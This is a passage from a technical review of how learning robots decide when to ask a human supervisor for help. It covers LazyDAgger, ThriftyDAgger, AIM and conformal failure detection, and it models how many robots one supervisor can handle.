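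Menda and colleagues had no method for choosing the thresholds, and their assumption about experts fails at *bottlenecks*, where even an expert has to go close to danger. For example, a robot that carries trays through a narrow doorway sees that doorway in every demonstration. The networks agree there, so doubt is low, but a small error still sends the tray into the frame.

### Deciding when help should end

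A robot that asks for help also needs a rule for taking control back. SafeDAgger uses the same prediction for both decisions, so control can switch back and forth rapidly when the prediction fluctuates around the threshold. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues made three changes to produce fewer, longer interventions.

While the supervisor is steering, LazyDAgger compares the supervisor's actual action with the one the policy proposes, so it doesn't have to rely on a prediction. It returns control to the policy only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Similarly, a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 avoids constant switching around a single temperature.

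Suppose the robot asks for help when the difference exceeds 0.10, and the differences over seven steps are 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.009. With a single threshold, the supervisor takes over three times, for one step each. If the robot regains control only when the difference falls below 0.01, the supervisor takes over once and steers for all seven steps.

The third change adds small random disturbances to the supervisor's actions. The robot carries out the disturbed action, but the computer stores the one the supervisor intended. This takes the robot into slightly different states, so the supervisor demonstrates a wider range of corrections. A program can easily supervise this way, but a person might find it harder. Kelly and colleagues warned that people overcorrect when a machine does not follow their commands.

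When a program acted as the supervisor in three simulated locomotion tasks, LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79, 56 and 46 per cent compared with SafeDAgger and performed the tasks at least as well. Removing either the direct comparison or the disturbances usually worsened performance.

Hoque and colleagues then tested the request rules on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. A person helped by clicking and dragging on a picture of the cloth. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn during the test. In ten attempts under each condition, the robot completed the task zero times alone, twice with SafeDAgger's rule and eight times with LazyDAgger's. Context switches fell from 53 with SafeDAgger to 21 with LazyDAgger, while human actions rose from 34 to 43. In five of SafeDAgger's eight failures, the robot used up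 its 15 allowed actions, which Hoque and colleagues attribute to help ending too soon.

The improvement in the cloth test came from using the supervisor's actual actions to decide when help should end, which is also the easiest of the three changes to adopt. The test did not include the other two changes, a lower return threshold and random disturbances, because both thresholds had the same value and no disturbances were added.

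LazyDAgger still relies on SafeDAgger's prediction to start an intervention. It failed twice with the cloth, both times because the robot did not ask for help when its action differed greatly from the supervisor's. The thresholds also need manual tuning. Hoque and colleagues had to repeat a training run for each new setting, which they acknowledge places an unnecessary burden on the supervisor.

### ThriftyDAgger

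ThriftyDAgger uses two signs of trouble, *novelty* and *risk*, and sets its own thresholds. Novelty is essentially EnsembleDAgger's doubt. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque and colleagues train five policy networks, each on a different random sample of the supervisor's data. An action has several components, such as sideways movement, vertical movement and rotation:

Novelty(s) = the average, over all components, of the variance among the five networks' outputs in state s

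For example, suppose the five networks propose sideways movements of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.02. If their vertical movements are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their variance is 0.004. If these were the only two components, novelty would be the average of the two variances, 0.012.

Risk addresses the bottleneck problem by estimating whether the policy will complete the task. A separate network learns a function Q(s, a), the estimated chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The training target is

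- 1 if s is a goal state
- γ × Q(s′, a′) otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. The discount γ slightly lowers the value of later success. Hoque and colleagues use 0.9999, so a certain success 100 steps away still has a value of about 0.99. Risk is the remainder:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

When an attempt succeeds, the goal state has a target of 1. The state before it gets a target close to 1, and with repeated training the high values spread backwards along the route. If the policy usually gets stuck in a state, the high values rarely reach that state, and its estimated risk stays high even when it appears in many demonstrations. The estimate only needs to separate risky states from the rest, which is easier than ranking every possible action.

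The risk network also needs recordings of the robot working alone, to learn where the policy fails. In the simulations, Hoque and colleagues collected ten of these attempts every 2,000 training steps. With a real robot, someone may have to reset the scene after each attempt, and the formula for supervisor burden doesn't include that work.

The robot asks for help if

Novelty(s) > δₕ **or** Risk(s, a) > βₕ

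Either condition is enough because the risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states. The supervisor keeps control until

difference between the two actions < δᵣ **and** Risk(s, a) < βᵣ

The difference is the squared distance between the supervisor's action and the policy's. A small difference suggests that the robot is back in a familiar state, where the risk estimate is more reliable. As in LazyDAgger, the robot must meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it, because βᵣ is lower than βₕ.

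### Setting thresholds from a budget

A supervisor can't be expected to know whether a novelty of 0.04 is high. ThriftyDAgger instead takes one more intuitive number, α, the share of timesteps at which the robot should request an intervention. The software then sets the thresholds from recorded data:

- **δₕ and βₕ:** The levels of novelty and risk that a share α of the policy's previously visited states exceed. With α = 0.01 and 2,000 recorded states, 20 states lie above each threshold.
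- **βᵣ:** The median risk in those states.
- **δᵣ:** The mean difference between the policy's actions and the supervisor's in states that the supervisor visited.

The software recalculates the thresholds as the policy changes. The first two are *quantiles*, which rank states against each other, so they identify the policy's worst moments whether or not those moments are dangerous.

Requests can exceed the budget because novelty and risk each get the full share α, so together they could prompt requests at almost twice that rate. In the ring-threading experiment, with α at 1 per cent, Hoque and colleagues report switching rates of 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk.

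α limits how often help starts but not how long it lasts. In that experiment, the supervisor controlled the robot for 4,153 of 10,000 steps, or 42 per cent, over 84 interventions. Someone who set α to 1 per cent would therefore spend far more than 1 per cent of the day on the robot.

### One attempt, step by step

In this invented example, a robot has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It asks for help if novelty exceeds 0.040 or risk exceeds 0.60. It takes back control when the difference between the actions is below 0.020 and risk is below 0.15.

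| Step | Situation | Novelty | Difference | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The gripper approaches the ring | 0.010 | unknown | 0.20 | Robot continues |
| 41 | The ring lies at an unusual angle | 0.055 | unknown | 0.35 | Robot asks for help |
| 50 | The supervisor has lined up the gripper | not needed | 0.015 | 0.25 | Supervisor keeps control |
| 56 | The gripper holds the ring securely | not needed | 0.012 | 0.10 | Robot takes over after this step |
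| 90 | The ring is wedged against the cylinder | 0.012 | unknown | 0.70 | Robot asks for help |
| 97 | The ring is level above the cylinder | not needed | 0.010 | 0.08 | Robot takes over after this step |
| 101 | The ring is on the cylinder | | | | Task complete |

At step 41, the robot requests help because of novelty, even though risk is moderate. At step 50, risk is far below the level that would prompt a new request but still above the return threshold. If the robot used one risk threshold both to request help and to take back control, it would take over just before the grasp.

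At step 90, the situation is familiar because every demonstration passes close to the cylinder. The five networks therefore agree, and a rule based only on the variance of their outputs would let the robot keep pushing.

The supervisor acts from step 41 to step 56 and from step 90 to step 97, for a total of 24 actions in two interventions. After the attempt, the computer adds these actions to the training data, retrains the five policy networks and the risk network, and recalculates the thresholds.

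### Results on the ring task

In the simulated ring task, which Hoque and colleagues call peg insertion, every interactive method started with the same 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps. Hoque and colleagues then tested each policy alone in 100 attempts. The table counts only human actions beyond the initial demonstrations:

| Method | Successes alone, out of 100 | Human actions | Successful training attempts |
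|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | 1,317 | not applicable |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 996 | 37 of 67 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 2,555 | 62 of 80 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 936 | 72 of 81 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy, outperforming even the human-gated HG-DAgger. Hoque and colleagues conclude that its requests were as informative as interventions chosen by an expert. But ThriftyDAgger collected 2.4 times as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so its policy may have been better because it had more data rather than because the robot asked at better moments. Stopping each method after the same number of human actions would help separate the two explanations.

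The *ablations*, versions with one part removed, offer some evidence that timing matters too. Without the novelty rule, ThriftyDAgger collected 850 more human actions than HG-DAgger but produced a slightly worse policy, so extra data alone does not guarantee a better result. The version without the risk rule is harder to interpret because it collected less than a quarter as much human data as the full method. Its lower score could reflect missed bottlenecks, a lack of data or both.

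The results also appear to come from one training run per method. The 100 test attempts show fairly clearly that this ThriftyDAgger policy was better than this HG-DAgger policy, but another training run could have produced a smaller or larger gap.

During training with HG-DAgger, the person completed the task in all 83 attempts, while ThriftyDAgger failed in 10 of 86 despite having a person on call. These failures matter little in simulation, but on a real robot each one could mean a reset or a broken part.

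Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained policies with a supervisor available to help. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger and 11 for LazyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger's robot fails about a quarter of the time on its own, so it must have asked for help early enough to prevent those failures. The supervisor took 426 actions to help it, or about 21 per attempt. LazyDAgger's policy did barely better with help available than without it, which suggests that its robot often failed to ask.

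### Stacking blocks and routing a cable

ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger disappeared on a second simulated task, stacking one block on another. HG-DAgger's policy succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts and ThriftyDAgger's in 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ThriftyDAgger used fewer interventions, 153 compared with 201, but more human actions, 4,196 compared with 2,858. It would therefore save the supervisor time only if each handover took longer than about 28 actions.

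Both parts of the request rule seemed useful for stacking. The success rate fell to 31 per cent without the risk part and to 8 per cent without the novelty part. Without the novelty part, the robot asked for help only 37 times during training.

In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot had to guide a red cable around four pegs in a figure of eight. The policy saw only small camera images, so the test also checked whether novelty and risk estimates worked without exact measurements of the objects' positions. Training started with 25 demonstrations and continued for 1,500 steps.

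The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for HG-DAgger and none for behaviour cloning. A difference of two successes is too small to establish that ThriftyDAgger is better than HG-DAgger. The two methods also required similar amounts of human work: ThriftyDAgger took 27 interventions and 347 human actions, and HG-DAgger took 31 interventions and 301 actions. With help available, the ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger policies succeeded every time.

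Matching HG-DAgger is still a good result if ThriftyDAgger frees the supervisor from watching. ThriftyDAgger's supervisor could in principle have done something else between the 27 requests, while HG-DAgger's had to watch throughout. The physical test did not measure this benefit, but Hoque and colleagues' user study did.

### Three robots and a memory game

The ten participants in the user study supervised three ring-threading robots with all four interactive methods, in random order. With the robot-gated methods, they played the card-matching game between requests. If several robots needed help, their requests went into a queue, and the participant dealt with all of them before returning to the game.

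| Method | Tasks completed by the robots | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time, in timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | no game | not reported |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 per cent more tasks than with the next best methods, and participants found 58 per cent more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants performed about 20 actions per completed task with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 39 with HG-DAgger, 43 with LazyDAgger and 78 with SafeDAgger.

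The comparison among the robot-gated methods is convincing because participants had to help the robots and find cards under each method. They did better at both with ThriftyDAgger, so they did not find more cards by neglecting the robots. SafeDAgger interrupted them most often, and they complained that its robots kept asking for help in very similar states.

HG-DAgger is harder to compare because its users did not play the memory game, so the study did not measure how many pairs a supervisor loses by using the method. Since the method's rules require full attention, an employer could reasonably assume that a supervisor would get no other work done, but the experiment did not test this.

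ThriftyDAgger's advantage in completed tasks is more impressive because HG-DAgger's users didn't have to play the game and could give the robots their full attention. Watching three robots at once was probably too much for them, and an HG-DAgger user with only one robot might do much better.

The simulation may also have made robot-gated supervision look easier than it is. In the underlying ring task, the simulation pauses until the supervisor presses a key. If the user study kept this feature, a participant who was slow to leave the card game used up real time but none of the 350 timesteps. A real robot could drop the ring while it waited for help.

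The workload ratings need similar caution. Participants rated HG-DAgger as more demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger, but with HG-DAgger they watched the robots constantly, while with ThriftyDAgger they alternated between controlling robots and playing a card game. Some of the difference could be because the game was more enjoyable than watching robots. A condition in which people wait for ThriftyDAgger's requests without a game would show how much.

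Each condition lasted 350 timesteps, which took between 10 and 13 minutes, and all four together took about 44 minutes. This is long enough to compare interruptions and workload, but too short to show how supervisors tire over a shift or whether they would still respond promptly to a request in their sixth hour. Randomizing the order of the conditions spread any fatigue across the methods but did not measure it.

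ThriftyDAgger remains a standard reference. *Physical AI* uses it as the example of robot-gated requests and notes that its success depends on the accuracy of both estimates. Variance is the more disputed of the two. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that it misses some dangers and makes the robot ask for help where its policy is already competent.

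### Predicting whether help will be useful

Asking for help benefits a robot only if the supervisor can help. SafeDAgger and its successors assume that the supervisor's actions are good, but nearly a third of the takeovers in *Q-OIL* left the robot further from success. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for robots that explore tunnels. The operators help by placing waypoints on a map, and the robots do not learn to navigate from this help.

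A neural network receives the robot's recent movements, a local map and the history of alerts. It learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. These predictions help the network represent the situation, and a third output estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of continuing alone. The robot chooses the option with the higher value.

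The training reward depends on what happens after an alert:

- **The operator helps and the robot explores more ground:** between 6 and 11, depending on the size of the gain.
- **The operator helps but the robot makes no progress:** −1.
- **Nobody helps and the robot recovers alone:** −1, because the alert was unnecessary.
- **Nobody helps and the robot stays stuck:** 1, because the alert was justified.

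When it does not raise an alert, the robot receives a reward of 1 for a step that extends the explored area and −1 for a step that does not. Jiang and colleagues trained the network on 134 recorded simulation episodes, with simulated novices and experts modelled on data from 27 people. They compared it with simpler rules, including one that raises an alert when the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explores no new ground in 10 seconds.

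In the reported results, the learned rule improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts, both in simulation and in a study with a physical robot. Novices benefited, and experts did no worse. The approach is sensible because the right moment to ask depends on who will answer. But the reward measures only the robot's progress, with no penalty for taking the operator's time when help works. If the operator has other work to do, the reward would also need to include a penalty for interruptions.

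## Do robots ask at the right moments?

A robot that decides when to request help can make two kinds of mistake. It can ask when it would have managed alone, or not ask when it is about to fail. An unnecessary request makes the supervisor switch tasks, but at least the supervisor notices it. A missed request may go unnoticed. If the supervisor has turned to other work, nobody sees the gripper scratch the table, and the log of requests looks the same as it would after a successful attempt.

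Moving the threshold on a score such as novelty or risk has the same effect as moving a supervisor's criterion: it reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. In this invented example, a robot makes 100 attempts, 20 of which would fail without help:

| Threshold | Failures preceded by a request | Silent failures | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
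| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

If a silent failure wastes ten minutes and an unnecessary request wastes one, the lowest threshold wastes the least time, 42 minutes compared with 48 for the middle threshold and 102 for the highest. If a failure wastes only five minutes, the middle threshold is best, at 28 minutes. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a score that better separates failing attempts from the rest.

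The same trade-off appears in real data. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained two small networks to predict when a VLA policy needed help, based on how uncertain the policy was about its output. One network learned from human labels for every step, and the other learned only from whether each attempt had succeeded. In failed attempts, the network trained on step labels requested help at 47 per cent of steps, compared with 11 per cent for the other. It also asked earlier, at step 5.6 on average rather than 7.9, but it interrupted successful attempts about six times as often. The evaluation compared requests with labels, so it does not show whether help at those moments would have saved the attempt.

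### Learning where the expert would disagree

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Cai and colleagues presented the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which is designed to predict directly when the expert would object, instead of inferring that a situation is dangerous because it is unfamiliar.

Training begins with one or two human-gated attempts. A network then learns a *proxy value*, Q(s, a), which should be high when the expert would object to action a in state s. (In ThriftyDAgger, a high Q is a good sign. Here it is a bad one.) For each state in which the expert took control, the network learns two things:

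- The expert's own action should score −1.
- The current policy's action should score +1, if it differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance ε.

In symbols, training minimises

average of [Q(s, aₕ) + 1]² + average of f × [Q(s, aᵣ) − 1]²

where aₕ is the expert's action, aᵣ is the policy's action, and f is 1 if the squared distance between them exceeds ε and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the expert steers 0.3 to the left where the policy would go straight, and ε is 0.02. The squared distance is 0.09, which exceeds ε, so f is 1. If the network currently gives the expert's action a score of −0.5 and the policy's action 0.2, the loss is 0.25 + 0.64, or 0.89, and training pushes the two scores apart. Later the policy improves and steers 0.25 to the left. The squared distance is now 0.0025, so the second term disappears. Training no longer pushes the score of the policy's action towards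 +1. Because that action is close to the expert's, its score tends to fall towards −1 too, and the robot is less likely to ask.

A second loss applies to states where the expert never intervened. It pulls the score of each step towards 0.99 times the highest score available at the next step. High scores therefore spread backwards to the moments before a mistake, so the robot can ask for help before making one. Removing this loss cut success on the driving task from 82 to 57 per cent, and much of AIM's benefit therefore seems to depend on it.

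In AIM, the robot requests help when its score exceeds β, the 95th percentile of the current policy's scores in the states recorded while the robot was driving itself. It takes back control when its action is within ε of the expert's. A percentile is an odd choice for a method whose requests should decline over time, because 5 per cent of the recorded states lie above it however good the policy becomes. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, warn that recalculating such a threshold for each new policy keeps the request rate roughly constant. AIM's requests did decline in its experiments, perhaps because the recorded states include some from when the policy was still poor.

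### What the AIM experiments measured

Cai and colleagues tested AIM in two simulations. In MetaDrive, a car must reach its destination through heavy traffic, with 50 maps for training and 50 others for testing. In MiniGrid, an agent that sees only the 7 × 7 squares around it must open a series of doors to reach a goal. Each method could use at most 2,000 *expert-involved steps*. Every step counts for human-gated methods, because the expert is always watching, while robot-gated methods count only the steps under the expert's control. PVP, in the table below, is a human-gated method that also learns a proxy value from takeovers.

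| Method | Driving: expert actions | Driving: success alone | Grid: expert actions | Grid: success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| PVP | 400 | 62% | 200 | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 60% | 2,000 | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |
| The expert itself | | 84% | | 78% |

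Cai and colleagues report that AIM improves on ThriftyDAgger by 40 per cent in takeover cost and learning efficiency. This is consistent with the success rates on the driving task, which were 82 per cent for AIM and 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger, a relative gain of 41 per cent with about the same number of expert actions. But the expert's share of control did not fall on that task, where the expert controlled 24 per cent of all training steps with AIM and 21 per cent with ThriftyDAgger. On the grid task, AIM used a fifth as many expert actions as ThriftyDAgger, a reduction of much more than 40 per cent.

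Neither simulation directly counts silent failures. The nearest measure is how often the policy disagreed with the expert at moments when the expert would brake or turn sharply. This rate fell faster with AIM than with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. That is good evidence that the AIM policy learned to handle the dangerous moments sooner, but it does not show how often the robot should have asked and didn't.

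Cai and colleagues used trained neural networks in place of human experts throughout, even in the "human-gated" phase, and they acknowledge that the paper includes no experiments with real people. The original SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger experiments also used programs, while the ThriftyDAgger experiments used people.

The choice of expert matters more for AIM than for most methods. Its simulated expert took over in the initial phase whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than ε, which is the kind of disagreement AIM learns to predict. The real supervisors in *Q-OIL* responded instead to several steps of lost progress, and many of their corrections were no better than what the robot was about to do. In those cases, AIM would treat the robot's action as a mistake and learn to ask for help that the robot didn't need.

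### Is variance really so bad?

Part of the case against variance comes from two drives in MetaDrive. In the first, the car in front of a novice policy suddenly turned right. The expert thought intervention was necessary, but the variance stayed below the threshold for requesting it. In the second, a proficient policy was handling a curve well, but the variance was high enough to trigger a request. AIM's score matched the expert's judgement both times.

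Both errors arise because networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong action, and can disagree harmlessly when several actions are good. On the second point, Firouzkouhi and colleagues note that the variance can stay high even where the robot has plenty of data.

However, two drives chosen as illustrations cannot show how often this happens. They also used a fixed threshold like EnsembleDAgger's, whereas ThriftyDAgger adjusts its thresholds and also estimates risk. Cai and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with AIM on a simple road with traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM asked for help only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger asked along almost the whole stretch. After 4,000 steps, AIM no longer asked for help, but ThriftyDAgger still did near the obstacles.

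A robot can calculate variance from ordinary demonstrations, before anyone has corrected the robot, whereas AIM has nothing to learn from until an expert has watched and intervened. Cai and colleagues gave every method the same two-attempt warm-up, which was fair but kept this practical advantage from showing in the comparisons. Two attempts take little effort in a simulator, but on a real robot someone must supervise them with a hand on the controls, and the proxy value won't reflect any dangers that person overlooks.

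Variance also rises in situations that no expert has labelled, such as when an unfamiliar object is on the table, where AIM's network can only extrapolate. A robot could reasonably use both, asking when the situation is unfamiliar or when the expert would probably disagree.

### Thresholds with guarantees

Several recent methods choose the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which limits the chance of a false alarm. For example, an engineer collects scores from 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 18th lowest. If the next successful run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent. This limit holds even if the score is crude, because it depends only on the ranking.

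Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, 2025) use this approach with a score for how unusual the robot's observations or actions are. They calibrate the score's threshold on successful runs only, because failures are too varied to collect in advance. A robot putting a square onto a peg, for example, might drop the square early or late, or leave it tilted. The threshold changes during a run, since a score that is normal during a grasp might indicate a failure later.

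This guarantee limits unnecessary requests but not silent failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Xu and colleagues report that in experiments their detector identified failures faster and more accurately than earlier ones, but the guarantee doesn't cover this. Timing also needs separate testing. *FailureSpot* (2026), which also calibrates on successful runs, compares the time of each alarm with the time when the failure began.

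Calibration can guarantee a limit on how often a robot fails to ask for help it needs, but it can also make the robot ask far too often. Karli and colleagues calibrated a simple uncertainty threshold to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps where the robot needed help. Under familiar conditions it caught 82 per cent of those steps, but only 32 per cent of its requests were necessary. Their network trained on step labels had no such guarantee, but it caught 78 per cent of the steps, and 80 per cent of its requests were necessary.

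*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes a related approach in which people only have to stop a run when it becomes unsafe. It uses those stops to build a warning system with guaranteed coverage of the unsafe states, and a warning can switch the robot to a backup safety mode. Someone still has to watch the run to know when to stop it.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues instead control the number of questions. Their robot measures how far each state is from the nearest states the expert has labelled, and asks the expert to label the distant ones after the attempt. On two of three simulated tasks, this took 66 and 48 per cent fewer labels than the earlier method that needed the fewest, and on the third it took 33 per cent more. The expert can answer in batches at a convenient time, but the answers come too late to prevent a failure.

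### When the policy or the setting changes

All these guarantees, except those that adapt during use, assume *exchangeability*, roughly that the calibration runs and the new runs could be swapped without anyone noticing. Training breaks this assumption because its purpose is to change the policy, as Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge. On a double-pendulum balancing task, they chose a threshold with a nominal request rate of 93 per cent, but the robot requested labels for about 3 per cent of the states. This gap was welcome, because the policy improved and the labelled data grew. With a threshold meant to limit silent failures, the actual rate of those failures could drift just as far from the nominal rate without anyone knowing.

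A change of setting can do as much damage to a robot's ability to tell when it needs help, even when the policy stays fixed. When Karli and colleagues moved the objects and added new ones, the share of steps needing help that were caught by thresholds calibrated only on the outcomes of attempts fell from 76 to 10 per cent. Even the network trained on step labels fell from 78 to 43 per cent.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, found a similar weakness in SAFE, a detector that uses a VLA policy's internal activations. They tested it on a real robot arm with clutter, different lighting and new objects, and scored it from 0 to 1 on both catching failures and avoiding false alarms. For one policy, SAFE averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds. Raising the alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed. Training and calibrating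 the detector on altered scenes and reworded instructions raised its score to 0.54. For a second policy, the same training and calibration raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

The altered scenes help only if they resemble what the robot will meet, and Rajaprakash and colleagues say that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. They also kept the policy frozen, whereas in interactive training each update could change the activations that the detector uses. Collecting new calibration runs after every update would take up much of the labour that the requests were supposed to save. For one real-robot policy, they had only 14 successful calibration runs in unaltered scenes, so the lowest false-alarm rate that ranking could guarantee was one in 15.

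There is some evidence that detectors can still work after the policy is updated. In simulation, Karli and colleagues applied their largest step-labelled detector to a differently trained version of the policy, and it identified 72 per cent of failed attempts without retraining. A detector trained on less data identified only 39 per cent.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, avoid the exchangeability assumption by adjusting the threshold during use. Their robot draws an interval around its planned action and asks for help when the interval becomes too wide. Whenever it learns the expert's action, it updates the interval:

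new width = old width + (γ / p) × (miss − α)

Here *miss* is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. α is the intended share of misses, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step. With α at 0.1 and γ / p at 0.01, a miss widens the interval by 0.009 and a hit narrows it by 0.001. Over time, the share of misses approaches 10 per cent, no matter how the policy or the expert changes.

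In simulation, when the expert started placing a cup somewhere new, the share of time under the expert's control immediately rose from about 20 to 60 per cent with Zhao and colleagues' method, compared with about 30 per cent with EnsembleDAgger. When only the robot's starting position changed, the two methods performed similarly. As Zhao and colleagues point out, their method's guarantee holds in the long run, while robot attempts are short. The guarantee also concerns the expert's actions, so the intervals can contain those actions 90 per cent of the time and still miss the one that prevents a crash.

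### How much watching remains

The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues also requires that the robot have some chance of learning the expert's action at every step. If the robot received the expert's action only when it asked, a confident but mistaken robot would keep a narrow interval and never ask, so its mistake would go uncorrected. In their test with a real arm wiping a whiteboard, the interface therefore also called on the operator at random, with a probability of 20 per cent at any point.

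Random checks would help any robot-gated scheme because they don't depend on the robot's own score. They can reveal failures that the score doesn't flag and provide an estimate of how common those failures are. The supervisor could review randomly chosen stretches of video between other jobs, which would avoid both interruptions and the long, uneventful watches in which people's attention fades.

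The supervisor should watch more closely at the start, when AIM needs its first takeovers and a detector needs its calibration runs, and again after a large policy update or a change in the workplace. Between those periods, occasional checks may be enough if failures are easy to repair. These checks catch a silent failure in progress only by luck and otherwise find it afterward, so a robot that could injure someone still needs either continuous supervision or a separate safety system that stops it without waiting for it to ask for help.

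## How should a few supervisors be divided among many robots?

A robot that asks for help at the right moment still won't get it if its supervisor is busy with another robot. The number of robots sharing a supervisor affects how often this happens, and the order of priority among them affects which ones go without help.

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away. In the simplest case, *interaction effort* is the time the person then has to spend on the robot.

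fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If a robot works alone for 110 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, it occupies its supervisor for 10 of every 120 seconds, so the ideal limit is 12 robots per supervisor. To reach that limit, each robot would have to need help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A robot that drives at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its fan-out rises although it covers no more ground. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the instructions could take the person more time than this saves.

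### Fan-out with real operators

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) measured how many robots people could keep moving. People in groups of eight, each with 18 simulated robots, raced for prize money to find ten targets in a maze. They steered a robot by dragging its goal across the screen.

| What the robot does at an obstacle | Average number moving, 35% obstacles | Average number moving, 22% obstacles |
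|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries to get closer | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around obstacles nearby | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random starting point and goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were consistently too long, because operators redirected robots heading for a dead end before they got stuck, and assigned short trips when they did not trust a robot to go further. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time a person believes it can. In their study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out.

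Interaction effort also seems to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to monitor more of them and work out each one's situation afresh. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, people could keep only 1.62 of them moving instead of 4.44, and the calculated effort per interaction fell from 3.51 to 2.53. A company that times how long it takes to help one robot, and uses that time to calculate how many robots a person can supervise, will probably assign too many.

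### Waiting for the supervisor

Real requests come at irregular times, so some robots have to wait even when the supervisor has enough time for all of them on average. The simplest standard model of a queue gives an idea of how long. It makes these assumptions:

- One supervisor helps one robot at a time, in the order of their requests.
- Requests arrive independently of each other, at a constant average rate.
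- The length of help varies randomly, with many short interventions and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- Switching between robots takes no time, and the supervisor never slows down.

The average wait before help begins is then

wait = average length of help × busy share / (1 − busy share)

where the busy share is the proportion of time the supervisor spends helping. If help takes 10 seconds on average, the waits are:

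| Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 190 seconds |

Waits grow so steeply because a supervisor cannot use quiet minutes to handle a burst of requests that arrives later. In a simulation of several operators sharing robots, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

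A constant request rate is realistic for a large fleet, where a few waiting robots make little difference. In a small fleet, each waiting robot slows the queue's growth because it makes no new requests. With the 12 robots from the earlier example, and random working times that average 110 seconds, the supervisor would be busy 84 per cent of the time and the average wait would be about 23 seconds. About nine robots would be working alone at any moment, compared with 11 in the ideal rotation.

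A delivery robot that has stopped on the pavement can usually wait 90 seconds for help, but a robot that is about to drop something has to be able to pause safely or predict the problem further ahead than the longest likely wait.

Supervisors can also shorten the wait by sharing one queue. If two supervisors each look after their own robots and are busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is 90 seconds. If both take requests from all the robots, it drops to about 43 seconds, because neither is ever idle while a robot waits for the other. But each supervisor then has to be familiar with twice as many robots, and the extra time needed to understand each situation could use up some of the gain.

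### Learning from the operator's choices

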